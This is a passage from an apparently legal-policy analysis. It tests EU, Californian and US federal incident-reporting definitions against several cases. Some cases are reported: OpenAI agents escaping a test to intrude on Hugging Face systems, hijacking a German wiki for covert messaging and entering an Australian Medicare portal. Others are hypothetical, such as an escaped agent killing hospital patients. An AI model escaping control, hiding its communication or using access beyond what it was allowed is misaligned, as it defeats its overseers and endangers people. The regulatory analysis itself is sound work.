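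The strongest argument, based on fundamental rights, is that the agents' access may have infringed data protection law if the private data included personal information about people in the EU. It is not known whether the data contained, for example, patient records or only test questions. The voluntary Code of Practice is easier to apply because it separately covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Its five-day limit would have run out on 25 July if OpenAI first learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July.

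It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports uncertainty about how this rule applies when a model escapes from a test and affects real systems. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the exemption probably covers the intrusion. Herbosch concludes that OpenAI had to report the intrusion, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

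GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement weakens OpenAI's claim to the exemption, because work on a model is hard to describe as purely pre-market testing if the company already sells a version of it. The research model did most of the damage, and if it had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much better claim. That would be an odd result, since an unreleased model may be more capable than anything on sale and outsiders know less about it.

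OpenAI told the Commission about the intrusion before it became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. As Mondaq explains, such a request is a preliminary tool used before any formal proceedings, so it does not show that the Commission considers the incident serious.

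Companies' own reports are not much clearer evidence. OpenAI filed a formal report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had not filed one about the separate "RubyGems" incident (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A company may report a minor incident out of caution and not report a worse one because it reads the law differently.

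Apart from Snow's remark, no authority appears to have published a classification of the Hugging Face intrusion. It would probably qualify for immediate escalation under Gomez and colleagues' test, because the third criterion covers a developer's loss of control and does not require a measurement of the damage.

### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the TechRadar article on late notification, OpenAI reported a breach to Australia 84 days after it happened. This was presumably the Medicare breach, in which case the government learned of it between 24 August and 22 September.

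The most important missing fact for judging the delay is the date OpenAI discovered the access, because the 84 days do not show how long it waited after that. Under a 15-day limit running from discovery, OpenAI would have been late only if it had discovered the access in the first 68 days.

Under the US federal definition, the classification depends mainly on what OpenAI had told the agents to do. If nobody had instructed them to enter the portal and they had to get past a control to do so, the access was a control incident. If they only opened pages that any visitor could see, it might have been a near miss or no incident at all.

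In California, access alone would not count as a critical safety incident. It would become one if even one person were injured because the agents had escaped OpenAI's control, for example if they changed a patient's record and a doctor then gave the wrong treatment. Evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI could also matter, but only if it showed an increased catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition fits poorly because its fundamental rights category concerns obligations under EU law, and Australian law governs most Australian patients' records. Stealing a million records from Australia's Medicare might therefore fall outside that category, although the same theft from a French insurer would fall within it. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches might still apply to the Medicare theft.

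Australia's crisis framework may suit this case better than it suits most AI incidents, because unauthorised access to patients' records would count as a cyber incident whether or not AI was involved.

### A power failure that kills 20 people

Suppose an AI system that balances electricity supply and demand fails during a heatwave. Twenty people die and 25 are seriously injured. The failure causes $0.4 billion in property damage, and businesses lose $3 billion in output.

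The power failure is below both thresholds for a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53. It killed or seriously injured 45 people, and the law requires more than 50. The property damage is less than half of the $1 billion threshold. Including lost output would take the total well above $1 billion, but the law counts only "damage to, or loss of, property".

The California Legislature defined property to include intangible property, so a lawyer could argue that some of the lost output, such as the value of cancelled contracts, was lost property. The total would exceed $1 billion if more than a fifth of the $3 billion in lost output counted as property. A court would probably treat most of that output as lost income instead.

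SB 53 also does not count casualties and property damage together. Its thresholds imply a rate of $20 million per casualty, so 45 casualties are equivalent to $0.9 billion, and adding the property damage brings the total to $1.3 billion. At that rate, this power failure is worse than one that hurts nobody and destroys $1.1 billion of property, but only the second would pass a threshold.

Even with six more casualties, the power failure might not be a catastrophe under SB 53. The law also requires that the model helped with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful oversight. A system that only misjudged demand did none of these things, so on this reading the failure would not qualify even if it killed 500 people.

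The developer might still have to report the failure. If the system used a frontier model and the developer lost control of that model, a single death or injury would make it a critical safety incident. The duty to report therefore depends more on what went wrong with the system than on how many people died.

Under the EU AI Act, one death is enough to require a report if the AI system directly or indirectly led to it. The Act lists systems that help keep the electricity supply safe as high-risk, although the duty to report will probably have little effect on them before December 2027. After that, Article 73 would give the provider up to 10 days to report because people had died. The two-day limit for infrastructure applies only to a "serious and irreversible" disruption, so it might not apply if engineers restored the power within hours. A provider that was unsure which limit applied would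 be wise to send an incomplete report within two days.

The US federal definition of a control incident does not depend on the number of deaths. A wrong forecast by an agent doing its assigned job does not qualify. If the agent had overridden a limit on its authority and cut off a city without instructions, that would qualify even if nobody died.

### Ten linked events

Suppose an agent built on a frontier model escapes its developer's control and interferes with drug pumps at ten hospitals, killing ten patients at each. The 100 deaths are twice California's figure, but a catastrophic risk must involve harm "arising from a single incident", and SB 53 does not define that phrase.

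If the agent releases one piece of harmful software that reaches all ten hospitals overnight, a court would very likely find a single incident. It should probably do the same if the software lies dormant and the deaths occur over three months. The words "arising from" suggest that a court should count the agent's actions, not the places or dates of the deaths.

The harder case is an agent that attacks a new hospital each week for ten weeks, killing ten people each time. The developer could argue that these are ten separate incidents, because legislators deleted "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill. This argument is strong because the deleted words describe the case almost exactly. The victims' families could reply that the incident was the agent's escape, and that all ten attacks arose from it. Their argument would be much weaker if the developer had regained control after the third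 attack and then lost it again.

A court could also decide that only some of the attacks belong together. Five attacks would total exactly 50 deaths, which is not "more than 50", so the families would need to link at least six.

Whatever the court decided, the developer would have to report each attack as a loss of control that caused deaths. The Office of Emergency Services might therefore know about the pattern by the second or third week. But no rule would require the office to add the reports together or treat the tenth report more seriously than the first.

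Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion avoids this problem by grouping incidents that share a technical, capability-related or contextual root cause. It sets a different time limit for each type of cause. The ten attacks would probably count as one event with 100 deaths. An authority that adopted California's figure of 50 should therefore replace "single incident" with a similar grouping rule.

Grouping the attacks would matter less under the EU and US federal definitions, because neither has a higher class for them to reach.

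The table compares the cases under all three definitions, leaving aside whether a particular company had a duty to report.

| Case | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | US federal control incident | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok deepfakes | Probably, as an infringement of rights | Probably not | Probably not, because people asked for the images | How regulators interpret "infringement" |
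| Hugging Face intrusion | Disputed | No, according to a state official, but deception is arguable | Yes | Whether the data was personal; whether the testing exemption applies; whether the risk of catastrophe increased |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful, because the records were Australian | Not on access alone | Yes, if the agents bypassed a control without instructions | What the agents were told to do, and what they saw or changed |
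| Power failure with 20 deaths | Yes | Only if the developer lost control of a frontier model; below the catastrophic figures | Only if an agent exceeded its limits without instructions | Whether the system made a mistake or escaped control |
| Ten linked events with 100 deaths | Yes, for each event | Yes, for each event; catastrophic only if at least six count as one incident | Yes | Whether one act or one escape caused the deaths |
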